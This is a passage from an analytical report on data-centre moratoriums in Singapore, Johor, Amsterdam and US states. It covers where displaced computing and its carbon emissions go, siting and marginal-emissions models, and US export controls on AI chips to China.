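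The move probably raised carbon emissions. Singapore generates most of its electricity from gas, and its grid emits about 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kWh on average. Peninsular Malaysia's grid burns a lot of coal and averages above 0.7. On those averages, each tonne Singapore avoided by turning away a data centre led to at least 1.75 tonnes in Johor.

Johor then set its own limits. In 2024 the state formed a committee to vet data centres' use of water and power, and within months the committee had rejected nearly 30 per cent of applications. In November 2025 Johor stopped approving the two lowest tiers of data centre, which officials said could each use up to 50 million litres of water a day. A place that receives displaced computing can therefore restrict it too, which lowers leakage if developers cannot build elsewhere nearby.

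Amsterdam's moratorium is a weaker test of whether computing moves, because it was short compared with the time a project takes and companies that already had permits kept building. The city and neighbouring Haarlemmermeer stopped issuing permits in July 2019 because data centres were taking up land and grid capacity. They resumed a year later but confined growth to certain zones. In 2022 the Dutch government paused new very large data centres nationwide, except in two northern areas that already had them, partly to move the largest sites north.

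### New York, Texas, Oregon and Maine

American states began to impose pauses in 2026, but few of them stop all construction. The best known is New York's order, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 14 July. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) reports that the order pauses discretionary permits from the state's environmental agency and exempts some sites, such as those used mainly for medical care or education. A developer who already has those permits can keep building. ABC11's *New York won't build big data centers for a year* (2026) therefore overstated the order when it reported that no large data centre could be built for up to a year.

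The order also has no fixed end date and lasts until another state agency finishes reviewing data centres' effects on the grid, water, air and nearby communities, which Hochul expects to take about a year. It covers pending applications that the environmental agency had not yet accepted as complete, as the law firm Cuddy & Feder explains in *New York's First in Nation Statewide Large Data Center Moratorium*.

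SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks data-centre construction, estimates that the order has delayed nearly 1 GW of capacity (Davis and Olson, 2026, *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*). Developers had asked to connect nearly 12 GW of data centres to the state's grid by May, according to Linklaters' *New York Becomes First U.S. State to Impose a Statewide Data Center Moratorium*. The delay affects about 8 per cent of the requested capacity, though many of those requests would probably never have led to a building.

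New York's next rules could shift the burden in a different way. Jaffe (2026), in *States move to adopt data center rules*, reports that the state intends to make data centres generate their own electricity or pay a premium to connect to the grid. If developers choose gas generators, a pause on construction will have led them to replace grid electricity with gas, as Ireland's connection criteria did.

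Texas matters more because it is the largest American market. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres seeking grid connections, and Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) describes a freeze on approvals until the audit is complete. On 21 September the state also froze permits from its environmental agency. Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen's *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (2026) points out that this extended the freeze to on-site power, so developers can no longer avoid the grid queue by installing turbines that still need a permit.

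The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| State | Measure | Current position |
|---|---|---|
| New York | Pause on state environmental permits for sites of 50 MW or more | In force; a stricter bill is on its way to the governor |
| Texas | Audit of grid requests and freeze on environmental permits | In force; the grid operator aims to report on 10 December |
| Oregon | Freeze on state land, extended on 9 October to air and water-discharge permits | In force until 1 July 2027 |
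| Maine | Statewide moratorium bill | Vetoed in April |

Abbott would still have to reopen permitting after the Texas report, which he could do once the grid operator has finished its audit and the state's water board has completed a separate review. If the freeze lasts until the legislative session ends on 31 May, it will have run for about eight months. Barkin and colleagues expect Texas to add about 18 GW in 2028, close to 30 per cent of new American capacity, and call a prolonged freeze the biggest risk to their forecast.

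The Texas freeze is also the better test of whether projects relocate, because it blocks both grid power and new on-site generation, leaving developers fewer ways to stay. A freeze of a few months will mostly make developers wait, since land, equipment and contracts tie projects to their sites. Developers with 2028 projects that have not broken ground could still choose another state.

New York's pending bill would impose its own one-year moratorium on sites with a peak load above 20 MW, along with environmental assessments and new water and electricity rates, according to the New York State Senate's *NY State Senator Kristen Gonzalez Passes Data Center Moratorium*. Cuddy & Feder thought Hochul's order had made signing the bill unnecessary, but Dalban (2026) reports in *New York Lawmakers Say the State's Data Center Moratorium Doesn't Go Far Enough* that the bill was still making its way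 to her desk as of 3 December.

Maine's bill would have been the first statewide moratorium in the country. Even if the governor had signed it, it would have displaced almost no computing. Knuhtsen and colleagues found less than 5 MW of data-centre capacity planned in the state.

### Hundreds of local pauses

Counts of local restrictions vary widely. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight*, published in the summer, lists at least 100 localities with moratoriums. Davis and Olson put the number at more than 300 in October. ABC 10 News' *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) includes permanent bans as well as moratoriums in its count of towns, cities and counties.

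The counts differ partly because of timing. Local governments passed 173 moratoriums in June 2026, up from 8 in June 2025, according to the survey by Michael Bommarito that Davis and Olson use. The largest count also includes bans. These totals give a village with no suitable land or power line the same weight as a county full of data centres, so they measure public opposition better than they measure the effect on computing.

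The Indiana counties of Fulton, Marshall, Putnam and White had all enacted moratoriums by April, but Knuhtsen and colleagues found that none of them had any data centres, and at most they had early-stage proposals. Governments are also restricting data centres earlier. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026), from Data Center Watch, a group that tracks political risks to data centres, describes local and state governments acting before anyone has proposed a project.

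### The SemiAnalysis audit

In October, SemiAnalysis found that about 2.3 GW of the roughly 21 GW planned in areas with moratoriums was likely to face a delay. Only three projects made up that 2.3 GW, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The audit left out the Texas permit freeze. A similar count in September had found 1.5 GW of roughly 20 GW facing delay.

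The firm compared each project with the rule that might affect it. A moratorium may leave a project unaffected because it covers the wrong site (such as county land when the data centre is inside a city), pauses a permit that the developer already has or does not need, or expires before the developer needs the approval. If a county pauses building permits for 12 months, a project that needs its permit in 18 months loses no time, while one that was due to receive it next week loses almost a year.

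The project data come from SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model*, which covers more than 5,000 sites and lists property records, permits, power use, public-records requests and satellite images among its evidence. This method is much stronger than counting moratoriums or press releases because it can show whether a data centre has been built, for example by identifying cooling equipment on its roof.

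Outsiders cannot check which 2.3 GW SemiAnalysis counted or how it judged each permit, because the firm sells the model and does not publish the full list of projects. Its customers include investors and companies with money in the industry, who have good reason to want accurate forecasts. But the firm has also argued publicly and forcefully that moratoriums do little.

The audit also covers only projects that the firm already tracks, so it misses developers who see a moratorium and go elsewhere without ever proposing a site in that county. This may be the most common kind of relocation, because it costs the developer so little. The audit will therefore underestimate displacement, most of all where governments act before developers propose sites.

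Timing partly explains the low figure. Barkin and colleagues expect the top 20 states to add 33.8 GW of capacity in 2027. About three-quarters of that is already under construction, so a pause on new permits can do little to stop it. They expect 62.2 GW of additions in 2028, and construction has not started on most of that capacity. A moratorium passed in 2026 may have its main effect in 2028, if local governments extend it or replace it with a permanent ban.

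### Why other counts are higher

Other sources report much more disruption. EconoTimes' *Later U.S. Data Center Plans Face Greater Regulatory Risk After 2027* (2026) reports that local opposition accompanied at least $260 billion of cancelled American data-centre investment in 2026. The opposition did not necessarily cause the cancellations, since a project that faces protests may also lack a customer or a power supply.

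Dollar totals are hard to compare with gigawatts too. Project Jupiter, the OpenAI and Oracle data centre whose gas pipeline New Mexico blocked, is priced at $165 billion for a planned 2.45 GW of power. At that ratio, $260 billion would buy about 4 GW. If the prices of the cancelled projects exclude servers, which make up most of the cost of an AI data centre, the same sum could represent more than twice as much capacity.

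Counts of delays are broader still. Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) reported in February that more than a quarter of the 110 projects due in 2025 were late, according to the research firm Sightline Climate. Sightline then knew of only nine cancellations. It later estimated that about 5 GW of the 12 GW expected in the United States in 2026 was under construction. Several news outlets claimed from this that half of the year's data centres faced delay or cancellation.

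Knuhtsen and colleagues reject that claim. They say that two large companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, and that Sightline's list gives too much weight to speculative projects from inexperienced developers. One company promised 300 MW in 2026 as the first part of a 5 GW campus, but satellite images showed no work at the site. Nobody can attribute that data centre's absence to a moratorium.

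The Texas grid queue has the same problem on a larger scale. By April, developers had requested more than 410 GW of connections for large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of this as "phantom" data-centre demand. A county that bans a phantom project neither saves electricity nor shifts demand elsewhere.

The high and low counts therefore measure different things. Totals of cancelled investment show how many proposals failed in places with opposition, while the audit estimates how much real capacity a moratorium will delay. Neither includes sites that developers quietly avoided or tracks whether a blocked project's computing moved to another county.

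In November, SemiAnalysis cut its forecast for spending on AI chips in 2030, partly because of delays to 5.8 GW of American capacity, according to EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026). The delayed capacity is two and a half times the October figure, but late equipment and power shortages can also cause such delays.

### How much of the delayed capacity moved

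Iceotope, which sells cooling equipment, asserts in *Where compute goes when the moratoriums hit, part 1* that blocked investment moves elsewhere rather than disappearing. Its evidence is that the largest companies still plan to spend $785 billion. But national spending would also hold steady if the moratoriums had stopped almost nothing, which is roughly what the SemiAnalysis audit found.

A moratorium can displace only the projects it stops. If the 2.3 GW figure is right, at most 2.3 GW of tracked projects outside Texas could have moved because of the moratoriums, or 6 per cent of the 38 GW that SemiAnalysis expects to open in the United States in 2027. Less has probably moved so far, because a delayed project is usually still waiting at its original site.

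This low total is a poor guide to the leakage rate. If developers eventually rebuild 2 of the 2.3 GW elsewhere, the leakage rate for computing will be 87 per cent, even though the national total hardly changes. If most projects wait for the pause to end, both the leakage rate and the lasting saving will be near zero. Whether projects move or wait matters more for 2028, when pauses in Texas and other states could affect far more capacity.

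Pennsylvania is a plausible destination for projects that leave New York. Its governor has offered faster permits, tax incentives and state support to developers who meet certain standards, according to Truth on the Market. But nobody has yet documented a project that moved there because of New York's moratorium.

### Thresholds of 20, 50 and 100 MW

A low size threshold covers more of the industry but also more data centres that have little to do with AI, while a high one is easier to avoid by splitting a project. The newsletter Debate Arguments lists thresholds of 20 MW in Maine's bill and the one New York's legislature passed, and between 50 and 100 MW in proposals from Oklahoma, South Dakota, Vermont and Wisconsin.

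The table shows how many separate sites a developer would need to stay outside each limit, if the government did not add neighbouring sites together.

| Limit | Sites for 150 MW | Sites for 1 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Applies above 20 MW | 8 | 50 |
| Applies at 50 MW or more | 4 | 21 |
| Applies above 100 MW | 2 | 10 |

Splitting a medium-sized project to avoid a 100 MW limit looks easy, but splitting a 1 GW campus into 50 sites does not, partly because a large training run works best when its chips are close together. Thresholds are therefore more likely to change the size of inference sites and ordinary cloud facilities than to break up the largest AI campuses.

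A threshold can also encourage larger projects. President Trump's Executive Order 14318, which is meant to speed up federal permits, defines a data-centre project as one that adds more than 100 MW of demand for AI. A company planning 90 MW would have a reason to expand past 100 MW to qualify.

New York's order covers sites that "consume or can consume" 50 MW, as Linklaters quotes it, so an operator cannot avoid the order by installing 80 MW of equipment and promising to run it at half power. Splitting a project across several buildings is harder to prevent, because the state has to decide whether neighbouring buildings count as one data centre if they share an owner or a grid connection.

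There is no documented case of a developer shrinking or splitting a data centre to avoid a moratorium. The closest example concerns a power plant. The developers of Project Jupiter applied to run the project on two separate gas systems, East and West, and treated each as its own source of pollution. In New Mexico, a source that can emit 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year faces stricter review. The developers asked for limits of 248.90 and 249.97 tons.

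The state environment department did not accept those figures, finding that the East system could emit up to 521 tons and the West up to 388, and that both proposed limits were too close to the threshold to enforce. The developers withdrew the turbines in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead, with expected emissions of about 37 tons a year. Strict enforcement thus led to a design that emits much less nitrogen oxide, though fuel cells that run on gas still emit carbon dioxide. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect the campus to open in 2029, mainly because of the missing pipeline.

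It is too early to rule out developers doing the same with size limits on data centres. New York's order is less than five months old, and a site redesigned in response might not appear in public filings for some time. Researchers could test for this by plotting the size of new applications. If many cluster at 45 to 49 MW, with a gap just above 50, and earlier applications show no such pattern, the threshold is probably influencing what companies build. Researchers would then need to check who owns the smaller sites, because several may belong to one large project.

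## Models of where displaced computing would go

Few projects have visibly moved because of a limit, so researchers use siting models to simulate where displaced computing could go. A siting model places computing wherever total cost is lowest, within limits on power, water, land and network delay. Suppose developers need 100 MW, and building it costs $9 million per megawatt at site A and $11 million at site B. If A's grid can supply only 60 MW, the model puts 60 MW there and 40 MW at B. If a regulator then cuts A's limit to 20 MW, another 40 MW moves to B. The leakage rate for computing is 100 per cent because the model must place all 100 MW somewhere.

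Developers do not choose sites on cost alone, so a siting model shows where computing could go rather than where firms have put it. Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), in *Processing Power*, compared the location of American data centres with the pattern that would minimise the cost of running power plants. In 2024 and the first nine months of 2025, that pattern would have put 49 per cent of the computing on the Texas grid, which actually had 11.7 per cent. Virginia and the Carolinas would have had less than 1 per cent instead of 38.8 per cent. The calculation leaves out construction costs, network delay, skilled labour and connection queues, which also affect siting decisions. Counties with data centres have slightly higher industrial electricity prices than other counties, at 8.07 cents per kWh against 7.70.

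### A global model for 2030

Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, estimated construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and modelled where new data centres could go across 149 countries. They ran 36 scenarios, combining four IEA projections of data-centre growth with nine paths for climate policy. The model minimises construction and operating costs, plus a penalty for capacity still waiting for a connection, and does not include a carbon price.

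In Qu and colleagues' model, each data centre can use grid power or generate its own. The water it uses for cooling and on-site generation must stay within a regional budget, but the model does not count water used by power plants on the grid. It also excludes places where the cost of capital exceeds the expected return.

Most work has to go to a site that can reply within 100 milliseconds. Under the model's assumptions about cable routes and processing time, that site can be up to about 7,900 kilometres away. A quarter of AI work has no such limit, while 5 per cent of all computing has to stay local.

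Qu and colleagues compare relocation with a baseline in which developers expand the power supply around existing hubs. Relocation cuts annual emissions from new data centres by 38 per cent, from 184.9 to 114.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The lower figure includes 13.1 million tonnes from sending data over longer distances.

| Route | Change in annual emissions (million tonnes) |
|---|---|
| United States to Canada | −54.4 |
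| Central and Western Europe to the Nordic countries | −20.9 |
| Europe to the Middle East | +1.39 |
| Europe to North Africa | +16.8 |
| All routes, including others | −70.1 |

If local caps caused all of this relocation, the overall carbon leakage rate would be at most 62 per cent (114.8 ÷ 184.9), and lower if some of the capacity in both totals stayed where it was. On routes from Europe to the Middle East and North Africa, leakage would exceed 100 per cent.

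The best destinations also fill up as demand grows. Canada takes 46.7 per cent of the relocated capacity when demand grows slowly, but only 29.3 per cent when it grows fastest. In the fastest case, over 40 per cent of the capacity leaving European hubs goes to the Middle East. Carbon leakage could rise in the same way if many regions adopted caps at once, because they would all send computing to the same few clean grids.

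### Why a cheaper site can have higher emissions

A model that minimises cost will place data centres where land is cheap, water is sufficient or cables are good, even if the electricity there is dirtier. Land matters most to developers who generate their own power, and in Europe its price adds as much as $1.81 per watt to their construction costs. The model places capacity in the Arabian Peninsula because of its energy and network connections, although its grid emits more carbon per kWh than the grids of the European regions it would serve.

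A moderate carbon price might not change the decision to relocate. In the slow-growth scenario, relocation reduces average construction costs from $17.70 to $9.60 per watt. Spread over 20 years at 8 per cent interest, that saves about $825,000 a year for each megawatt. If the new site emits an extra half a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kWh, each megawatt adds 4,380 tonnes a year. The carbon price would have to reach almost $190 a tonne to cancel the saving.

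Those construction costs exclude servers, which are the largest expense at an AI data centre. The saving is therefore a much smaller share of the owner's total spending, and a company might give it up to stay near its customers or under a familiar legal system.

### Marginal emissions

The carbon effect of moving computing depends on which power plants change their output in response. Marginal emissions are the extra pollution per unit of a small increase in demand. A grid's average emissions usually understate the effect of a new data centre, because the average includes low-carbon plants that would have run anyway.

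Cote and Sun (2025), in *Locational Marginal Emissions for Carbon-Aware Data Center Operations in Large-Scale Power Grids*, simulated a year of hourly operation on the western American grid. The grid's average emissions were 202 kilograms per megawatt-hour, but its marginal emissions were 672. A constant 200 MW load adds about 1.18 million tonnes a year at the marginal rate, compared with 350,000 at the average rate.

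Using averages can also make a useless move look beneficial. Shi and Yan (2026), in *One number per hour is not enough*, studied PJM, the grid that serves Virginia and much of the eastern United States. In January and July 2025 its average was about 355 kilograms per megawatt-hour, but each megawatt-hour of added load caused about 670. On the averages, moving a data centre from PJM to the western grid would cut its emissions by 43 per cent. On the marginal figures, it would save nothing. The result depends on where in the West the data centre goes:

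| Destination | Marginal emissions (kg per MWh) | Carbon leakage rate for a move from PJM |
|---|---|---|
| Pacific Northwest and Montana | 90 | 13% |
| Western grid as a whole | 672 | 100% |
| Idaho, Wyoming, Colorado and Utah | 710 | 106% |

These rates are rough because they combine two models, and they assume that all the computing moves.

The same problem affects the saving from moving capacity to Canada. Qu and colleagues attribute that saving to Canada's grid emissions, which are more than 60 per cent below those of the United States. But if a data centre in Quebec uses hydropower that would otherwise have gone to New York, gas plants there may have to replace it. The saving would then be smaller than the comparison of the two grids suggests.

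Strictly, marginal emissions apply only to very small changes in demand. To test whether they also work for a data centre, Cote and Sun added a 200 MW load to the grid 1,000 times, each time at a random point and in a random hour. Total emissions rose by 14 per cent more than the marginal figures predicted.

A large load can use up the spare output of one plant and start drawing on the next. In one January hour in Shi and Yan's model, the first plant to respond burned coal and emitted 960 kilograms per megawatt-hour, but it had only 47.5 MW to spare. A gas plant emitting 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour supplied the rest of a 100 MW increase, so the average for the whole increase was about 660. In other hours, the next plant emits more than the first.

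These errors partly cancel out when added together. For a 200 MW load on PJM, the marginal figure is wrong by more than 10 per cent in 24 to 37 per cent of hours, depending on the month. It is still a good guide to where to put a data centre that will run all year, but a poor one for deciding whether to move a large block of work in a particular hour. Shi and Yan's model ignores limits on transmission lines, and including them would probably make the hourly errors more common.

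### Sites chosen for spare grid capacity

Developers could avoid some connection queues by building where the grid has room. Johnson, Blanford and Bistline (2026), in *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom*, modelled 49 GW of new American data-centre demand between 2024 and 2030. They compared the locations developers have announced with those that would need the fewest cuts in data centres' grid use, assuming no new power plants are built.

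Under the announced plans, the South Atlantic region, which includes Virginia, would get about 13 GW and roughly 70 million tonnes of added emissions a year. If developers followed spare capacity instead, it would get less than 4 GW and roughly 10 million tonnes.

Most of that 60 million tonne difference is not a net saving, because about 9 GW of computing would run somewhere else. Running constantly, it would use 79 TWh a year. If gas plants that emit 400 kilograms per megawatt-hour supplied that electricity, they would add about 32 million tonnes, a leakage rate of 53 per cent. Coal plants that emit 950 kilograms per megawatt-hour would add 75 million tonnes, more than the entire saving.

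The regional figures also exclude emissions from imported electricity. Under the announced plans, the South Atlantic would import an extra 29 TWh, and the model assigns the resulting emissions to the exporting regions. A state that counts only emissions within its borders would therefore underestimate the effect of its data centres, and a cap on in-state emissions could encourage more imports.

Building new data centres where the grid has spare capacity would keep the cuts in their grid use below 0.1 per cent of their annual electricity in every region. In the South Atlantic, the announced plans would require cuts in more than 550 hours a year. But even with 50 GW in the best locations, data centres in 14 of the 16 regions would have to cut their grid use by more than 90 per cent in at least one hour. They would have to shut down or run on batteries or generators, whose emissions the model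 leaves out. Johnson and colleagues describe their estimates of spare capacity as upper bounds, partly because they do not model bottlenecks within regions.

The emissions would also change as utilities build new plants. When Johnson and colleagues include this construction, the added supply emits up to 24 per cent less carbon per unit of electricity, because new solar farms and efficient gas plants displace older coal and gas generation. But new demand can also commit a region to fossil fuel. *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning* (2026) found that adding 500 MW of data centres to its planning model replaced a planned transmission upgrade with a 400 MW gas plant. Marginal emissions from today's grid are therefore a better guide to a data centre's emissions in its first few years than over its whole life.

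### Scheduling work for carbon and water together

A company with data centres in several regions can move individual jobs between them without building anything. Jiang, Basu Roy and colleagues (2025), in *WaterWise*, designed a scheduler that considers carbon and water together. It scores each possible location on the job's carbon and water footprints there, each measured relative to the worst location and given equal weight. For water, the scheduler adds direct and indirect use per kWh and multiplies the sum by one plus a scarcity factor, so a litre counts for more in a dry region.

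Jiang and colleagues tested the scheduler on servers in Zurich, Milan, Spain, Oregon and Mumbai, using a pattern of jobs recorded at Google. The scheduler cut the carbon footprint by about 21 per cent and the water footprint by about 14 per cent, compared with running every job where the user submitted it.

Optimising for carbon or water alone gave worse results for the other. Zurich had the lowest carbon emissions per kWh of the five regions, but its electricity used the most water, largely because of hydropower and biomass. Changing the weight given to carbon shifted the balance of savings. When jobs could take up to 50 per cent longer, a 70 per cent weight cut carbon by 31 per cent and water by 14 per cent, while a 30 per cent weight cut them by 25 and 21 per cent respectively.

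The test probably overstates the savings an AI company could achieve, for two reasons. First, the servers were only about 15 per cent busy on average, so the cleaner regions had plenty of room for extra jobs, whereas owners of expensive AI chips try to keep them running. Second, the scheduler uses each grid's average emissions, so sending a job to Zurich may look clean even if a gas plant elsewhere in Europe has to supply the extra power.

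Price differences can move computing to places where it causes more emissions. When Cote and Sun let eight simulated data centres shift work towards cheaper electricity, total emissions rose because some of the work moved from Los Angeles and Reno to Salt Lake City and Denver, where coal was often the cheapest source.

### Assumptions that could reverse the result

Network delay probably has little effect on whether relocation saves carbon. In Qu and colleagues' model, tightening the delay limit from 100 to 50 milliseconds increases the share of capacity still waiting for a connection by only about 3 per cent. The tighter limit would shorten the maximum distance to 3,750 kilometres, too short to serve London or Paris from Riyadh for most work. Canada would still be within range of many American cities, and the Nordic countries and North Africa would still be within range of much of Europe.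 The largest savings and the largest increase in the table could therefore both remain.

Financing matters more, because it determines which countries can compete. Over 20 years, a project that borrows at 14 per cent has annual capital costs about 48 per cent higher than one that borrows at 8 per cent. The difference favours countries with low financial risk, such as Canada and Norway, which also have clean grids. If governments in the Gulf or North Africa offered cheap loans or guarantees, more computing would probably go to places with dirtier power. Laws that require data to stay in a country could have the opposite effect, but the model does not include them.

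A data centre that moves to a region with a clean grid can still have high emissions if it generates its own power. In the Nordic countries, more than 60 per cent of the new capacity in the model generates its own power, helped by cheap renewable energy. In the United States, developers who leave the grid have mostly chosen gas. A data centre that moved from PJM to a site with turbines like those planned for Southaven, which would emit 535 kilograms per megawatt-hour, would have a carbon leakage rate of about 80 per cent, however clean the local grid was.

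The most important assumption is that total demand is fixed. Qu and colleagues require the model to place all the capacity projected for 2030 or count it as delayed, so it excludes the possibility that developers cancel projects because of a cap. If developers would otherwise have built all of that capacity near existing hubs, relocation cuts emissions by 38 per cent, to 115 million tonnes. If they would have built only half of it there, emissions without relocation would have been about 92 million tonnes, and relocation would increase them. Relocation reduces emissions only if developers would have built more than about 62 per cent of the capacity near existing hubs.

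Hernandez-Cortes, Meng and Weber (2026), in *The Environmental Costs and Geography of U.S. Data Center Expansion*, attribute 97 per cent of the projected rise in American data centres' carbon emissions between 2024 and 2030 to growth in electricity use and only 3 per cent to changes in location. They conclude that policies to steer where data centres are built would do little to reduce total emissions. But the 3 per cent reflects where companies already plan to build and does not measure how far a policy could change those plans. Marginal emissions in the 13 regions in the study range from 0.41 to 0.67 tons per megawatt-hour, so moving a data centre from the dirtiest region to the cleanest would cut its emissions by 39 per cent. Even if every data centre made that move, a 63 per cent increase in electricity use would cancel the saving. Smith and colleagues' 2026 report for Lawrence Berkeley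 National Laboratory projects a much larger increase, from 192 TWh in 2024 to 649 TWh in 2030.

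## What happened when the limit fell on chips or computing itself

In Qu and colleagues' siting model, developers can buy as many chips as they want. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted chips by requiring a licence to send the most advanced accelerators to China. The American government wants to slow Chinese AI, not to save water or power, but its controls are the largest test so far of a direct limit on computing. Chinese companies have responded by building their own chips, using stockpiled ones, renting computing abroad, obtaining restricted chips despite the rules and writing more efficient software. They have recovered part of the lost computing, though with greater use of electricity, and still have much less than they would buy if they could.

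### Why regulators choose chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argued early for governing AI through computing in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. Sellers can refuse to supply chips, whereas anyone can copy software or data. Regulators can count chips and rate their speed, and large AI data centres are hard to hide. The supply chain also depends on very few companies. Nvidia designs most of the world's accelerators, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Three companies produce nearly all the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that feeds data to the processor. Developers have no substitute for accelerators when training a leading model, whereas data centres without water can use fans for cooling.

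Counting has proved harder than that argument implies. A government can track legal exports, but not the chips another country makes for itself or obtains despite the rules. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, American officials cannot know how China uses its computing unless sellers have to identify their customers. Analysts usually measure computing in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same total rated performance. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the best-studied sites in China. Cottier and Bye's *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (2026) estimates its capacity at 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 36,000 to 141,000.

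### The American rules in December 2026

American policy on chip exports has both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips, and four months later the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, set conditions for licensing certain chips for China in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). One condition limits shipments of a product to China and Macau to 50 per cent of the number shipped to users in the United States. Because the limit is a ratio, it allows more exports as American sales grow. It also applies to each product separately, so the allowance for an older chip shrinks as American buyers move to newer ones.

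Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that companies headquartered in China have needed a licence to buy advanced chips anywhere in the world since 2023. They could still rent time on chips owned by others, but a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers rented computing too. *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as a way to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments.

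The rule works through the sale of the chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will use the chips to provide "significant" computing to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or risk losing access to future exports.

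"Significant" means a total processing performance above 12 million. This is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles, and summed over all the chips. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s, or about 300 of the newer B300s. At the efficiency of a modern American site, that much computing draws about 0.65 MW, far below the 50 MW at which New York's moratorium begins. Splitting the work is also harder than under most size thresholds, because the rule adds together data centres that share work over a network.

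The same rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, except when the buyer has its headquarters in the United States. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary saw a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion in these countries. A limit aimed at China therefore now affects both Singapore and Johor, the Malaysian state that took in some of Singapore's displaced data centres.

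### Domestic chips and a shrinking stockpile

Huawei designs China's leading AI chips, sold under the name Ascend. Epoch AI's study of Huawei's roadmap estimates that the company will produce 1.5 million of them in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Nvidia will sell 5.9 million chips, each with far more computing power. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, put the totals at 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia, roughly 25 times as many.

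Memory is the main bottleneck. Before American controls on HBM took effect in December 2024, Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million foreign stacks, enough for 1 to 2 million Ascend chips. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Its central estimate of this year's production shows how much Huawei still depends on foreign parts:

| Memory used | Ascend chips in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Slower, cheaper memory, probably made in China | 750,000 |
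| Foreign HBM from the stockpile or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Other smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

About a third of the chips rely on foreign memory that will be hard to replace. Epoch AI estimates that with Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, Huawei's output could stay around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if Huawei obtained ten times as much smuggled memory as domestic memory in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, it would produce only about 11 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia.

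In 2028, the weak performance of Huawei's chips will hold the company back almost as much as its memory shortage. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will then have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as Chinese suppliers provide to Huawei, and 9 times as much computing for each gigabyte. American rules also block sales of advanced lithography machines to China, so SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, packs transistors about half as densely as TSMC does. The American controls cover finished chips, their memory and the machines that make them, and so remove several substitutes at once, whereas a water cap usually leaves power unregulated.

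*Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company has put off selling its chips abroad, which suggests that the limit is restricting supply. China can still build large systems from domestic parts. *China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, describes a cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators in Zhengzhou that could meet 5 to 10 per cent of the country's demand for AI output if it were used for nothing else.

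The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* is more pessimistic about Huawei's prospects, projecting that even a hundredfold rise in production by 2027 would leave the company below half of Nvidia's output. This is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimates, which imply that a hundredfold rise from 2026 would give Huawei 88 million H100-equivalents, almost four times what Nvidia will ship this year.

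Controls may also strengthen China's chip industry over time. Developers who cannot buy Nvidia chips have to fix the faults in Huawei's software, which makes the next developer's work easier. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. But DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on hand, and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

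### Rented and diverted chips

When a company rents computing abroad, the electricity use moves to another country while the company stays where it is. For example, a model owned by a company in China runs on chips and electricity in Malaysia. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the November rule. Thomas estimates that an AI data centre earns about $10 million to $12 million per megawatt a year. At that rate, $12.58 billion would pay for a little over 1 GW for one year, or about 230 MW for five years.

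It is too early to know how much of that computing Chinese companies will lose, because the rule is less than three weeks old and the deadline for existing services is 17 February 2027. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese developers may train models at home and run them overseas. Other customers will probably take the chips that Chinese companies give up, because AI companies elsewhere are short of computing.

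Nvidia had already told foreign cloud companies to earn at least 51 per cent of their revenue outside China, according to *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026). Like an intensity standard, the requirement lets a company's Chinese sales grow as long as its other sales keep pace.

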